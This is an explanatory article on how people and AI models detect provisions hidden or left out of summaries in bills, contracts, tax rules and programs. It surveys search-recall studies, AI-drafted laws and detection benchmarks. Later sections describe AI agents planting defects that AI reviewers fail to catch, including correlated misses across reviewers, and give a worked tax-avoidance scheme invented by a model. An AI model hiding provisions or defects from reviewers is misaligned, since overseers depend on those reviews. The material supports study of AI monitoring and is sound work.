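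The US House's Comparative Print Suite shows how a bill may amend existing law and how the bill's text changes from one version to the next, according to a report by the Clerk of the House. The Next Web notes that the tool returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence. A person can then check that passage by hand. Comparing text doesn't reveal when a new rule conflicts with an old one that the bill never mentions, and a court may still decide that the new rule has replaced the old one.

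The reader should compare the contract with the summary last. Before substitution, clause 14 and the summary match almost word for word, which would reassure the reader, but afterwards they plainly differ. The reader should check that a clause supports every promise in the summary, and that the summary mentions every clause with an important effect. Any important clause the summary omits may be an undisclosed provision of any of the five kinds, though a short summary of a long contract will leave out a lot for innocent reasons.

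AI-written summaries make this last comparison more important. The Congressional Research Service, which summarises bills for the US Congress, has tested AI on its backlog. FedScoop (2026) reports that less than 3% of the AI summaries met the service's standards. Summaries can fail for many reasons, so the rest didn't necessarily leave out a provision.

Even someone who reads a document perfectly can miss an effect that depends on facts outside it. A 2013 Massachusetts bill would have restricted the commercial use of data that online services collect from schoolchildren. According to *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, a 2023 essay by Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier, the bill came from Microsoft's lobbyists, who wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. To see that aim, a reader would have had to know how the two companies made money.

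### How much a search misses

People are tempted to search long documents instead of reading them. The classic measurement of how much they miss is *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985). It studied just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, that lawyers were using to defend a large company in a lawsuit. The lawyers could search the documents for any combination of words using IBM's STAIRS system.

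The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two experienced paralegals turned these into searches. The lawyers read the documents these found and could ask for more searches until they stated in writing that they were satisfied. They had set their own standard of finding at least 75% of the relevant documents.

The researchers then took random samples from parts of the collection that the searches had not retrieved but that seemed likely to contain relevant material. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. Across the 40 requests with calculated results, recall averaged 20%, ranging from 2.8% to 78.7%, and precision averaged 79%. The lawyers could see that most of the retrieved documents were useful, but they could not see the ones they were missing. Because the samples covered only part of the collection, the true average recall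 was at most 20%.

Most of the misses occurred because nobody could guess the words other people had used. The lawyers wanted everything about one accident. Critics of the company's conduct called it an accident, but people who might have been to blame called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". One technical system had at least five names across different documents, and the researchers were still finding more when they ran out of time after 40 hours.

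Searches that require several words at once make this worse. If a searcher thinks of each useful word with probability *s*, and a relevant document contains it with probability *d*, then a search that requires *k* words finds a share of

(*s* × *d*)ᵏ

of the relevant documents, assuming that the words occur independently. With both probabilities at 0.7 and five words, that is 0.49⁵, or less than 3%. The paralegals often used four or five words, because a single common word could return more than 10,000 documents.

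Some combination of words would have found almost any set of documents, so one could blame the searchers rather than the system. Blair and Maron compared this to selling someone a combination lock and leaving them to discover the combination. They also had a lawyer redo five of the searches in person. Average recall went from 10.7% to 15.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Salton (1986), a pioneer of automatic retrieval who had reported better results on small collections, objected to the broader claim that full-text search works badly compared with manual indexing. His objection is fair, because the study did not measure how manual indexing would have done on the same documents. He also pointed to ways of broadening a search, such as cutting off word endings and adding synonyms or related terms. Neither point does much to explain why the lawyers thought they had found nearly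 four times as much as they had. Modern systems can also match words by meaning, so 20% is a poor estimate of what a legal team would find today.

Reading everything doesn't guarantee high recall either. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, used data from a 2009 exercise at TREC, a research conference that runs shared tests of search methods. Two teams used technology-assisted review, in which people judge some of the documents and software uses their judgements to rank or select the rest. Both teams got better results than the official TREC assessors could have achieved by reading the entire collection.

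Across five topics, the two teams averaged 77% recall and 85% precision, compared with 59% and 32% for manual review. The large gain was in precision. Grossman and Cormack could not statistically establish a difference in recall, which matters most to someone looking for a hidden provision. They had also picked two of the most successful teams, so the result shows what such methods can do when skilled teams use them. Other lawyers have since disputed how much the data prove about human review in general.

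These studies measure how well people find relevant documents, and nobody in them had hidden a clause. A contract is also far shorter than 350,000 pages, so one person may be able to read all of it. But someone who searches a long agreement for "terminate" will find clause 14 and miss the definition of "Notice", much as the lawyers missed the "unfortunate situation". The lawyers' task was easier in one respect, because they recognised relevant documents when they saw them, and their judgements hardly varied on a second viewing. A contract reader may not recognise the problem, because someone can read the definition of "Notice" and see nothing wrong.

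### The Porto Alegre ordinance

In June 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write a municipal law. His prompt, which appears in a record from the city council (Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre), asked only for a ban on charging property owners to replace stolen water meters. ChatGPT returned eight articles and a justification.

Rosário submitted the text without telling his 35 colleagues where it came from, the Associated Press reported. The council's legal committee, of which he was vice-chairman, found no legal obstacle in its vote of 22 August (Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, 2023). The full council passed the bill in October, and the mayor signed it in November. Rosário revealed its source only after that. Some councillors felt duped, and one wanted the law revoked.

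The ordinance contains rules that Rosário had not requested, though nobody has reported anything hidden in it. ChatGPT gave the water department 30 days to replace a stolen meter and waived the owner's water bill if the department took longer. Rosário told The Wall Street Journal that he had never thought of that clause. ChatGPT also let the department charge owners whose negligence had made the theft possible. The justification explained both the waiver and the negligence rule, so a councillor who read it would have known about them.

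The official heading of Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar nº 993, de 23 de novembro de 2023* (2023) describes a ban on charging users for replacing stolen meters, but it omits the exception for negligence. The exception is in the third paragraph of a new article that the ordinance adds to a 1987 law, and the last line brings the ordinance into force on publication. The enacted text is short enough that someone reading it in full could find the exception in a minute, though a thorough reader would also check the 1987 law.

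The council's record shows that its drafting office revised Rosário's text before the vote, although the press reported that the text was exactly as ChatGPT wrote it. The office changed "owner" to "user of the service", dropped an article on further regulations and rewrote the negligence rule. ChatGPT's version said the department *may* charge for a new meter if the owner was negligent, while the revised version says it charges *only* if the user was negligent in preventing the theft. Out of context, the revised rule could protect a user who had smashed the meter, though a court would probably not read it that way, since the article is about theft. The drafting office left the justification unchanged, and a human revision can create a mismatch between a text and its description as easily as an AI system can.

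Others have used ChatGPT openly. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) reports that Senator Barry Finegold drafted a Massachusetts bill with ChatGPT to show what the tool could do. He wanted all text generated this way to carry a visible mark. Such a mark would have prevented the complaints in Porto Alegre, but a reader would still have had to find the negligence exception.

### AI in government drafting

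By 2026, the use of AI to draft rules had moved well beyond individual politicians' experiments. In January, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, but Gemini's sample appeared to lack the text of the regulation. The department's top lawyer told colleagues, "We want good enough," and wanted drafts in 20 minutes.

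The Treasury has also reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). US agencies publish a proposed rule with a preamble that explains it to the public, and such a tool could affect both the rule and the preamble that readers compare it with. The presenter at the Transportation Department reportedly dismissed most preamble text as "word salad". If the same system writes the rule and the preamble, a reader needs some other statement of what the agency intended.

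Congress uses AI with few controls. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes staff who draft amendments with chatbots, and one who pasted Claude's summary of an amendment into the public record with the words "Claude responded" still in it. House guidance forbids staff from letting AI finalise legislation, but nobody the newspaper asked knew of either chamber disciplining anyone for breaking its AI rules. Some lawmakers also use AI to review bills. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes a state legislator who uploads draft bills to a language model to check particular provisions.

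Lawyers in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel would normally catch a bad definition. Someone who has advised the office told Politico that its staff spend longer fixing AI-drafted bills than they would spend writing them. According to the office's own testimony, reported by The Next Web, requests rose by only 5.7% over the first 13 months of the current Congress compared with the previous one, so any extra burden probably comes more from the condition of the drafts than from their number. The office has hired many more lawyers since 2019, but its lawyers' average experience has fallen by 22%.

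Politico found no entirely AI-written bill that had been put to a vote in either chamber. This finding is narrow because it leaves out bills that are only partly AI-written, such as one with a single AI-written definition. The known errors, such as wrong citations and a narrow definition of "state", look accidental, but people who lose access to a programme by accident are affected in the same way as people excluded deliberately.

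### Small provisions for narrow interests

In *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, Sanders and Schneier argued that AI could make deliberately undisclosed provisions much more common. They were concerned with "microlegislation", the political scientist Amy McKay's term for small pieces of proposed law that serve narrow interests, sometimes in unexpected ways. McKay studied 564 amendments to the US health reform of 2009 and the positions of 866 lobbying groups. She found that some lobbyists' comments had gone straight into amendments, and that a group's donations to senators on the committee improved an amendment's chances.

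The essay describes three tasks for an AI system: proposing small changes to a bill and predicting whether a reader would recognise them as important, estimating what each change was worth to a client, and working out which legislators might support it and why. Sanders and Schneier thought that existing tools could already attempt all three, and that AI would let lobbyists work on many more bills at once, including in state and local bodies where they now have little presence. They expected the benefits to go mainly to interests that are already powerful, since people would still have to supply the money and the personal access.

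McKay's study shows that lobbyists were getting small provisions into bills long before language models existed, although it measures their influence, not whether the provisions were concealed. In 2023, Sanders and Schneier called the use of AI for this purpose hypothetical and told The Washington Times that they had not seen lobbying firms use such tools. By August 2026, according to Politico, outside groups were using Claude and ChatGPT to draft legislation. No public case shows that any of them used AI to make a provision hard to notice. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful case would be hard to detect and people who draft with AI often don't disclose it.

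The least certain step in the essay's argument is that language models can predict what a reader will overlook. The evidence given is that they summarise documents well, but a model that can identify a bill's main points may not be able to predict what a tired legislative assistant will miss. Drafting may also not be what holds back federal lobbyists, who can already afford lawyers. The argument seems stronger for a town council with no legal staff.

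Sanders and Schneier don't expect software that recognises AI-written text to help much, because lobbyists would edit the drafts. They recommend narrower bills, more time between an amendment and the vote, and fuller disclosure of what lobbyists ask for. They worry about very large bills that Congress has to pass, because a legislator who finds a bad provision in one may have little power to remove it. Disclosure would help with cases like the student data bill, where the missing fact was who wanted the law.

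Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, focus more on how AI could help reviewers. If an insurance bill repeatedly lists the same kinds of disaster but leaves one out in one place, software can flag the omission, which a person might miss by page 400. They point out that such details can matter a great deal. In 2015, four badly drafted words nearly brought down the US health reform in court and endangered the health care of more than seven million people.

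## How well do software and AI models find such provisions?

Software can flag the missing disaster in Sanders and Schneier's example without any knowledge of insurance, by comparing one list in the bill with the others, much as a static analyser compares parts of a program. Applying the text to many invented cases and looking for surprising results is the equivalent of a test run. Language models can attempt both methods, and trials on contracts, tax rules and scientific papers give some idea of how well they do.

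### Checking the structure

A structural checker makes four lists: the terms a document defines (*D*), the terms it uses as if they had a definition (*U*), the places it refers to (*R*) and the places that exist (*P*). It then reports

undefined terms = *U* \ *D*, unused definitions = *D* \ *U*, broken references = *R* \ *P*,

along with any term that has two definitions. This is easy to automate where drafters capitalise their defined terms.

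The invented service contract passes all of these checks because it defines "Notice" once and clause 14 uses the term. A cross-reference to a schedule of fees or an exception to an exception can pass them too. The checker is more likely to catch late commencement dates, provided it also compares dates, and silent repeals, because it can list the clauses that still mention a deleted one.

Contradictions are harder to find, because the software has to recognise that two differently worded sentences can't both be true. ContraDoc, a dataset from 2024, tests this with documents that each contain one sentence contradicting another, such as "Zully donated her kidney" and "Zully never donated her kidney". *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, combining several answers per document, recognised 79% of the contradictory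 documents and wrongly flagged 30% of the clean ones. At those rates, if one document in 100 contained a contradiction, about one flagged document in 38 would contain one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

The definition of "Notice" contradicts only the summary, so a reviewer should give a contradiction checker both texts, preferably with the definitions already substituted.

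### Running a rule through cases

Suppose the summary of a grant scheme reads "Firms with up to ten staff receive €1,000 for each apprentice." The full rule, including a definition from a later page, is:

```
grant = 1,000 × number of apprentices
    exception: if staff > 10, grant = 0
staff = everyone who worked for the firm at any time in the year,
        including apprentices
```

Four cases are enough to reveal what the summary leaves out:

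| Firm | Jobs, not counting apprentices | People who held them | Apprentices | Staff | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 8 | 8 | 1 | 9 | €1,000 |
| Same bakery | 8 | 8 | 2 | 10 | €2,000 |
| Same bakery | 8 | 8 | 3 | 11 | €0 |
| Café | 4 | 10 | 1 | 11 | €0 |

The bakery loses €2,000 by taking on a third apprentice. The café has half as many jobs as the bakery but gets nothing, because ten people held those four jobs during the year. The scheme excludes small firms whose staff change often, and readers could not tell this from the summary.

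A computer can run thousands of such cases, but, as in software testing, it needs a way to recognise a wrong result. One useful rule is that an extra apprentice should never lower the grant. This flags the bakery but not the café. To flag the café, the computer needs a second rule, that firms with the same number of jobs and apprentices should get the same grant. The cases also have to record how many people held each job, because the café case can't arise if the tester enters only one number for staff.

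Someone first has to turn the rule into code. *Catala* (2021), a paper by Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, presents a programming language for this purpose. Laws tend to state a general rule and add exceptions later, often many pages away. Catala's logic works the same way. The general rule applies unless the condition for an exception is true, and if two exceptions apply and neither has priority, the program reports a conflict. Catala's compiler turns the rules into a form that programmers can translate into ordinary languages. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko proved this compilation method correct and used Catala to express complex sections of US tax law and the French family benefits calculation.

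That proof doesn't cover the translation from legal prose to Catala, in which a person has to decide what "staff" means. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) say it is unclear whether such translation can scale, because even a few sections of tax law take so much work.

Once the rules are in code, software can search them for loopholes. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025), Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles let simulated taxpayers try different actions within a formal model of the law and treat unusual profits as a sign of a possible loophole. Profit is a convenient test because nobody has to predict what the loophole will look like. But this test would miss the café's problem, because the café only loses money. The system is still a prototype and needs more rules and scenarios.

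### Shelter Check

Shelter Check, a proposal from 2022, would avoid the translation by having AI work directly from the legal text. According to *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023), the goal is for researchers, the tax authority, Congress and the courts to find tax-saving schemes before accountants and lawyers do. Many such schemes rely on effects that legislators neither intended nor disclosed.

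To test how close models were to this, Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote out 36 known schemes step by step, along with the relevant law. Each took an expert at least nine hours. They also wrote a version of each scheme with one step changed so that it clearly failed.

OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 34 or 35 of the 36 working schemes legally defensible. But they also judged 12, 20 and 14 of the broken ones defensible, respectively, for false alarm rates of 33% to 56%. The models accepted none of the broken versions as legally correct, a stricter standard, but this isn't evidence of skill because the researchers had rewritten the broken steps until the models rejected them all.

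Two older models also invented schemes from scratch, given only the law, the facts and the goal. An expert gave the top grade to 11 of 36 from o1-preview and 7 of 36 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. Here is how it works, with invented figures:

1. A taxpayer owns 90% of an investment fund. The fund makes two opposite bets, so that one gains €100 when the other loses €100.
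2. The fund closes the losing bet, and the taxpayer reports 90% of the loss, or €90.
3. Other investors put in money until the taxpayer's share falls to 10%.
4. The fund closes the winning bet in the same tax year, and the taxpayer reports 10% of the gain, or €10.

The taxpayer deducts a net €80 although the two bets together lost nothing. US law restricts such paired bets, but closing both in the same tax year avoids the restriction. A reader could understand each rule and still miss the combined effect.

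The models were much worse at sorting good schemes from bad. When three newer models graded a selection of the invented schemes, their grades had a rank correlation of only 0.30 to 0.48 with the expert's (1 would be perfect agreement). A tax authority would still need lawyers to check most of the suggestions.

### Altered contracts

In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to put flaws into US commercial contracts, producing more than 7,500 altered files. The flaws were vague wording, missing text, misused terms, broken structure and inconsistencies. Some conflicted with another part of the contract and others with the law.

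In the simplest test, four models gave a yes-or-no answer about whether a contract contained any discrepancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall in almost every category, at 90% or more, but its precision never exceeded 50%. For terms that conflicted with the rest of the contract, in one of the two collections, its recall was 91.4%, its precision 48.6% and its accuracy 47.7%. These figures imply about 1.01 clean contracts for each altered one, so

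false alarm rate ≈ 0.914 × (1/0.486 − 1) / 1.01 ≈ 95%.

The model answered "yes" slightly more often for clean contracts than for altered ones, so its answer did not help identify the altered ones. According to the paper, the models received both the original and the altered documents in this test. If they saw the two side by side, the result is even worse, because ordinary comparison software would have marked the change.

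When asked to name the law that a flaw violated, even the best model was right in fewer than 14% of cases. All four models were small or fast and are now old, so CLAUSE is poor evidence about the best systems of late 2026. Its flaws were also easier to find than the "Notice" clause in one respect, because many conflicted with something a reader could identify. Roy Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that they tested flaws in isolation, whereas in a real contract a vague definition may cause a problem in a different clause.

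### Errors in scientific papers

Tests on scientific papers offer better evidence of how fast the models are improving. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best model, o3, found 21.1% of these errors (recall), and 6.1% of the errors it reported were on the list (precision). The true precision could be slightly higher, because Son and colleagues counted every criticism outside their list as a false alarm. With four attempts per paper, o3 found 37.8% of the errors at least once.

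A year later, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in mathematics or computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single pass. Google's tool, which uses the same model, found 26 (89.7%). It divides a paper into segments by theme and uses more computing time on the difficult ones. A separate agent examines each segment with the whole paper available, and another combines the reports and checks them with web searches.

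The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. The 2026 grading accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, and o3 had already done best on equations and proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have seen some of the retraction notices in training. The improvement is probably still real. Jayaram and colleagues give no false alarm rate for these papers, but they surveyed authors who had used earlier versions of the tool. Only 56% at one conference and 65% at another found its comments mostly or entirely factual.

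In the largest expert assessment of AI reviews so far, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The assessment did not start from a list of known errors. On average, 82% to 86% of each AI reviewer's criticisms were correct, compared with 92% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the lowest-rated.

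About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made, and 82% of those were correct, so AI reviewers can find real problems that people miss. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism far more often than two people did (21% of pairs against 3%), so a second model probably adds less than a second person would.

The gap between 86% correct in the 45-scientist study and 6% precision on SPOT is smaller than it looks, because almost any paper deserves several criticisms, whereas most SPOT papers have only one listed error. Someone looking for a single hidden provision faces the same problem as the models on SPOT. The study can't be used to calculate recall, because nobody knows every flaw in its 82 papers.

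### Why a quoted fact is easier to find

The scientists also noticed that AI reviewers lost track of material across long papers and supplementary files. Models are nonetheless very good at "needle in a haystack" tests, in which they must find one specified fact in a long text. *SCOUT* (2026) describes leading models as near-perfect on these tests. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) calls RULER, the standard long-text test, largely saturated, meaning the best models score too highly for it to separate them.

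A needle test gives the model something to search for. If the question is "What is the penalty for late payment?", the model can look for those words or similar ones and stop when it finds the answer. A model searching for undisclosed effects has no such phrase to look for and no obvious point at which to stop. The effect may also depend on two passages that each look harmless alone, as with clause 14 and the definition of "Notice".

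*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) tested some of these difficulties separately. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had to find one group of words that met certain conditions, it succeeded in 93% of texts. When the prompt asked for all such groups, its score fell to 59%, although each text still contained only one. GPT-5.4's score fell only from 95% to 93%.

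Near-misses did much more damage. In another task, the models had to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order among about 26,000 random ones. Jain and Velingker then added eight groups that would have been correct if two neighbouring words had not been swapped:

| Text | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added near-misses | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Near-misses scattered through the text | 1% | 0% | 2% |
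| Near-misses grouped near the answer | 98% | 70% | 64% |

A contract can contain many near-misses of this kind, because an unusual clause may look just like dozens of standard ones. But the test probably exaggerates the problem, because most failures occurred when the models reached their output length limit, and contracts aren't random words. With words from real documents, scattered near-misses lowered Opus 4.6's score only from 61% to 49%. The grouped results suggest putting all the similar clauses next to each other before asking a model which one differs.

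Models also have difficulty combining information from several passages. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) measured how GPT-4.1's accuracy changed as irrelevant text increased the input from 256 to 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57.0% on questions with an answer in a single passage, and from 57.5% to 30.5% on questions that required several passages.

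### How length affects accuracy

Longer inputs can reduce accuracy even when a model finds everything it needs. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that five models' performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, although they could retrieve all the relevant facts. The drop was smaller when the model repeated those facts before answering. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the steepest losses were in combining information across documents, where one Qwen model's score fell from 93% at 32,000 tokens to 61% at 200,000.

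The format in which a model receives a document also affects its accuracy. In *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model that received raw PDF files answered 57.4% of questions correctly on documents of 50 to 75 pages, but only 14.8% on those of 125 to 150 pages. With page images or extracted text, accuracy barely changed with length. A reviewer can therefore avoid some of this loss of accuracy by first converting the PDF to images or text.

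Most of the documents in those tests were shorter than a large bill. *XL-DocBench* (2026) has 1,519 questions on professional documents that average 297 pages. The best system, GPT-5.4 with a search tool that selected pages for it, answered 44.0% correctly. It scored 40.2% on legal and regulatory texts, 41.0% on following chains of references and 49.2% on compliance questions, which include special cases and exceptions. All the models that read the documents directly did worse on longer ones. *XL-DocBench* leaves out easier questions, so these scores understate how models would do on an ordinary selection.

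The same benchmark includes questions that the documents can't answer. GPT-5.2 recognised 84% of these when it read the text directly, but GPT-5.4 recognised only 22% when it used one of the search systems. That weakness could produce false alarms in a review. If someone asks which clause stops a customer from leaving, the system might name one even if the contract has no such clause.

The newest models handle long documents better. In *VELD-QA* (October 2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.8 to 4.3 percentage points higher with the whole document than with three pages chosen by a search tool, though this advantage shrank on documents of more than 100 pages. They still scored 2.3 to 4.8 points lower with the whole document than with exactly the right pages. Length seems to be a fairly small handicap for these models when they have a specific question, but these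 results don't show how well they would do without one.

### Flaws that an AI model inserted

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) may be the closest test of finding a provision hidden by an AI author. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted errors into machine learning papers, each error invalidating an important claim. Filtering out the trivial errors left 713 altered papers. Five models then ranked passages by how likely they were to contain an error. GPT-5 did best, ranking the right passage in its top three for 19.2% of papers and in its top ten for 39.1%, so a reader who checked all ten would still miss most of the errors.

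Researchers told the models in FLAWS to insert errors that make a paper wrong, whereas a hidden provision can be lawful, clearly written and consistent with the rest of the document. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) examines contract clauses drafted by AI models and covers 34 ways they can fail, but it evaluates the quality of the drafting.

No published benchmark seems to measure how often reviewers find a provision that an AI deliberately put in a long document and left out of the summary. Such a benchmark would also need documents of similar length without hidden provisions, to measure how often reviewers raise false alarms.

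## What does a review that finds nothing show?

A review may find nothing because the program has no hidden functionality or because the reviewer missed it. The second explanation is more likely when the reviewer's recall is low. Nobody seems to have measured recall for provisions that an AI has hidden in long documents, but there are some figures to calculate with for backdoors in programs.

### From a clean report to a probability

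Let *p* again be the share of programs with a backdoor, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate. The reviewer misses a backdoor in a share *p*(1 − *r*) of all programs and correctly passes a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). The chance that a program with a clean report has a backdoor is therefore

*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

In the BinaryAudit trial on compiled programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 49% recall and a 17% false alarm rate. If it reviewed 10,000 programs at those rates, and one in 100 had a backdoor, it would miss 51 of the 100 backdoors and correctly pass 8,217 of the 9,900 clean programs. Of the 8,268 programs it passed, 51, or 0.6%, would have a backdoor. A review that finds nothing would therefore lower the probability of a backdoor only slightly, from 1% to 0.6%.

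The 1% is an assumption, and other assumptions give very different results. The last column shows an imaginary reviewer with 95% recall and the same false alarm rate:

| Assumed share with a backdoor | After an alarm | After a clean report | After a clean report, with 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.006% | 0.0006% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.8% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 10 | 24% | 6.4% | 0.7% |
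| 1 in 2 | 74% | 38% | 5.7% |

The 0.006% in the first row is low mostly because the program had only a 0.01% chance of a backdoor before the review. The effect of the review is easier to separate from the reader's starting assumption using odds, the probability that there is a backdoor divided by the probability that there isn't. A clean report multiplies the odds by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*), whatever they were before. Here that is 0.51/0.83, or 0.61.

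The false alarm rate has little influence on this factor, so a vendor's claim of very few false alarms is almost no help in interpreting a clean report. Quesma lists GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest setting, with 46% recall and no false alarms, which gives a factor of 0.54. Its clean reports are about as informative as Gemini's, although its alarms are much stronger evidence.

These factors are probably slightly too pessimistic, because some of the 51% may have been alarms about the wrong function, which count as misses even though the program didn't get a clean report.

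Several clean reports should be better than one. If reviews were independent, ten clean ones with a factor of 0.61 would reduce a 1% chance to less than 0.01%, though a harmless program would pass all ten only 16% of the time. But a second review by the same model may repeat the first one's mistakes.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

When two reviewers do find things, the overlap between their findings can indicate how much is left. Biologists use the same idea to count animals. They catch and mark *n*₁ animals, release them, and later catch *n*₂, of which *m* already have a mark. The marked share of the second catch, *m*/*n*₂, should be close to the marked share of the whole population, *n*₁/*N*, so

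*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Plus Magazine gives an example with two people checking the same text. One finds 32 mistakes, the other 23, and 16 are on both lists. The estimated total is 32 × 23 / 16 = 46. Together they have found 32 + 23 − 16 = 39, so about seven remain.

Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, derived a formula for estimating the number of misprints in a book that two people have proofread. If there are *M* misprints and the proofreaders notice each one with probabilities *p* and *q*, they should find about *Mp* and *Mq* misprints, with about *Mpq* in common. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives *M*. According to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, a reader told the journal that Deming and Chandra Sekar had already published the estimate in 1949 and that demographers used it to count vital events such as births and deaths.

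Software engineers adopted capture-recapture in 1992, according to *capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. They wanted to know when to stop inspecting. This mattered because inspections catch only 57% of defects on average, according to a literature review cited by El Emam and Laitenberger (1999) in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*. Researchers at Bell Labs tried the method first, but they couldn't check its estimates because they didn't know the true number of defects in their documents.

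El Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections instead, with 48 combinations of inspector skill, defect difficulty and share of difficult defects. The best results came from a version by Chapman that corrects a bias in small samples:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1.

Using it to decide whether to inspect a document again worked better than never inspecting twice, which was the usual practice.

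Neither version of the formula helps when both reviews find nothing. The original requires dividing zero by zero, and Chapman's gives *N* = 0 regardless of how skilled or attentive the reviewers were.

### What concealment does to the estimate

The derivation assumes that the two readers' chances of noticing a misprint are independent, which Polya called an "essential assumption", and that every misprint is equally easy to notice. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that conclusions from a model with one fixed detection probability can be extremely misleading if some misprints are harder to spot than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that software doesn't fully meet the assumptions, so the method underestimates the number of faults that remain.

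An invented example shows why the error goes in that direction. A program has 40 ordinary flaws, which each reviewer finds with probability 0.8, and 10 concealed ones, which each finds with probability 0.1. On average, each reviewer finds 33 flaws, and 25.7 of these are found by both. The formula estimates a total of 42.4 flaws. Together the reviewers have found 40.3, so about two should remain, but nearly ten do, most of them concealed. If the concealed flaws were impossible to find, they would not affect *n*₁, *n*₂ or *m*, so the estimate would be the same whether there were ten of them or a thousand.

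CyberDual, the trial in which AI agents planted memory-safety defects, makes it possible to check independence against a known total. If the three AI reviewers missed defects independently, the share missed by all three in each setting would be the product of their separate miss rates. Yang and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it needs only their published figures:

| What the reviewer examined | Defects | Predicted misses by all three | Actual misses by all three |
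|---|---|---|---|
| One change, written for an assigned task | 349 | 0 | 0 |
| One change, whose author had the project's own fix | 312 | 0.3 | 11 |
| A batch of 50 to 199 changes | 427 | 3.5 | 17 |
| All settings | 1,088 | 3.8 | 28 |

The three reviewers all missed the same 28 defects, about seven times as many as expected if their misses were independent. Sixteen defects lack a score from one of the reviewers, but scoring them could only have raised that count. A defect also counts as missed if GPT-6-Sol rejected the change but repaired the wrong code, so not all 28 got three clean reports.

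The reviewers may miss the same defects because those defects are harder for every reviewer or because the reviewers learned similar habits. The table can't separate these explanations. On changes whose author had the project's own fix, the two Claude reviewers missed mostly the same defects. Their agreement was 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. In the batches, no pair scored above 0.24, but the three reviewers still jointly missed five times as many defects as independent misses would predict.

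On the same data, the two-reviewer formula estimates far too few missed defects. Sonnet 5 missed 154 defects and GPT-6-Sol missed 100. GPT-6-Sol caught 69% of those that Sonnet 5 missed, so both missed about 48. That leaves roughly 52 that only Sonnet 5 caught, 106 that only GPT-6-Sol caught and 882 that both caught. From those three counts alone, the formula estimates that both missed 52 × 106 / 882, or about six.

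Adding reviewers still helps. All three reviewers missed only 2.6% of the defects, while the best one alone missed 9.2%. But a team that multiplies its reviewers' miss rates will get a combined miss rate that is several times too low.

### Planting known items

A team can measure recall directly by planting known items in the material and counting how many the reviewer reports. This works even if the reviewer finds nothing else, a case in which the overlap method fails. If a team plants 20 undisclosed functions in a copy of a program and the reviewer finds 15, the estimated recall is 75%. If the reviewer also finds six undisclosed functions that the team didn't plant, the estimated total of such functions is 6 / 0.75 = 8, so about two remain unfound.

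A test with few planted items gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's recall. If the reviewer finds 15 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 51% to 91%. Even finding all 20 shows only that recall is above 86%, with 95% confidence. To show that recall is above 99%, the reviewer would have to find all of about 300 planted items.

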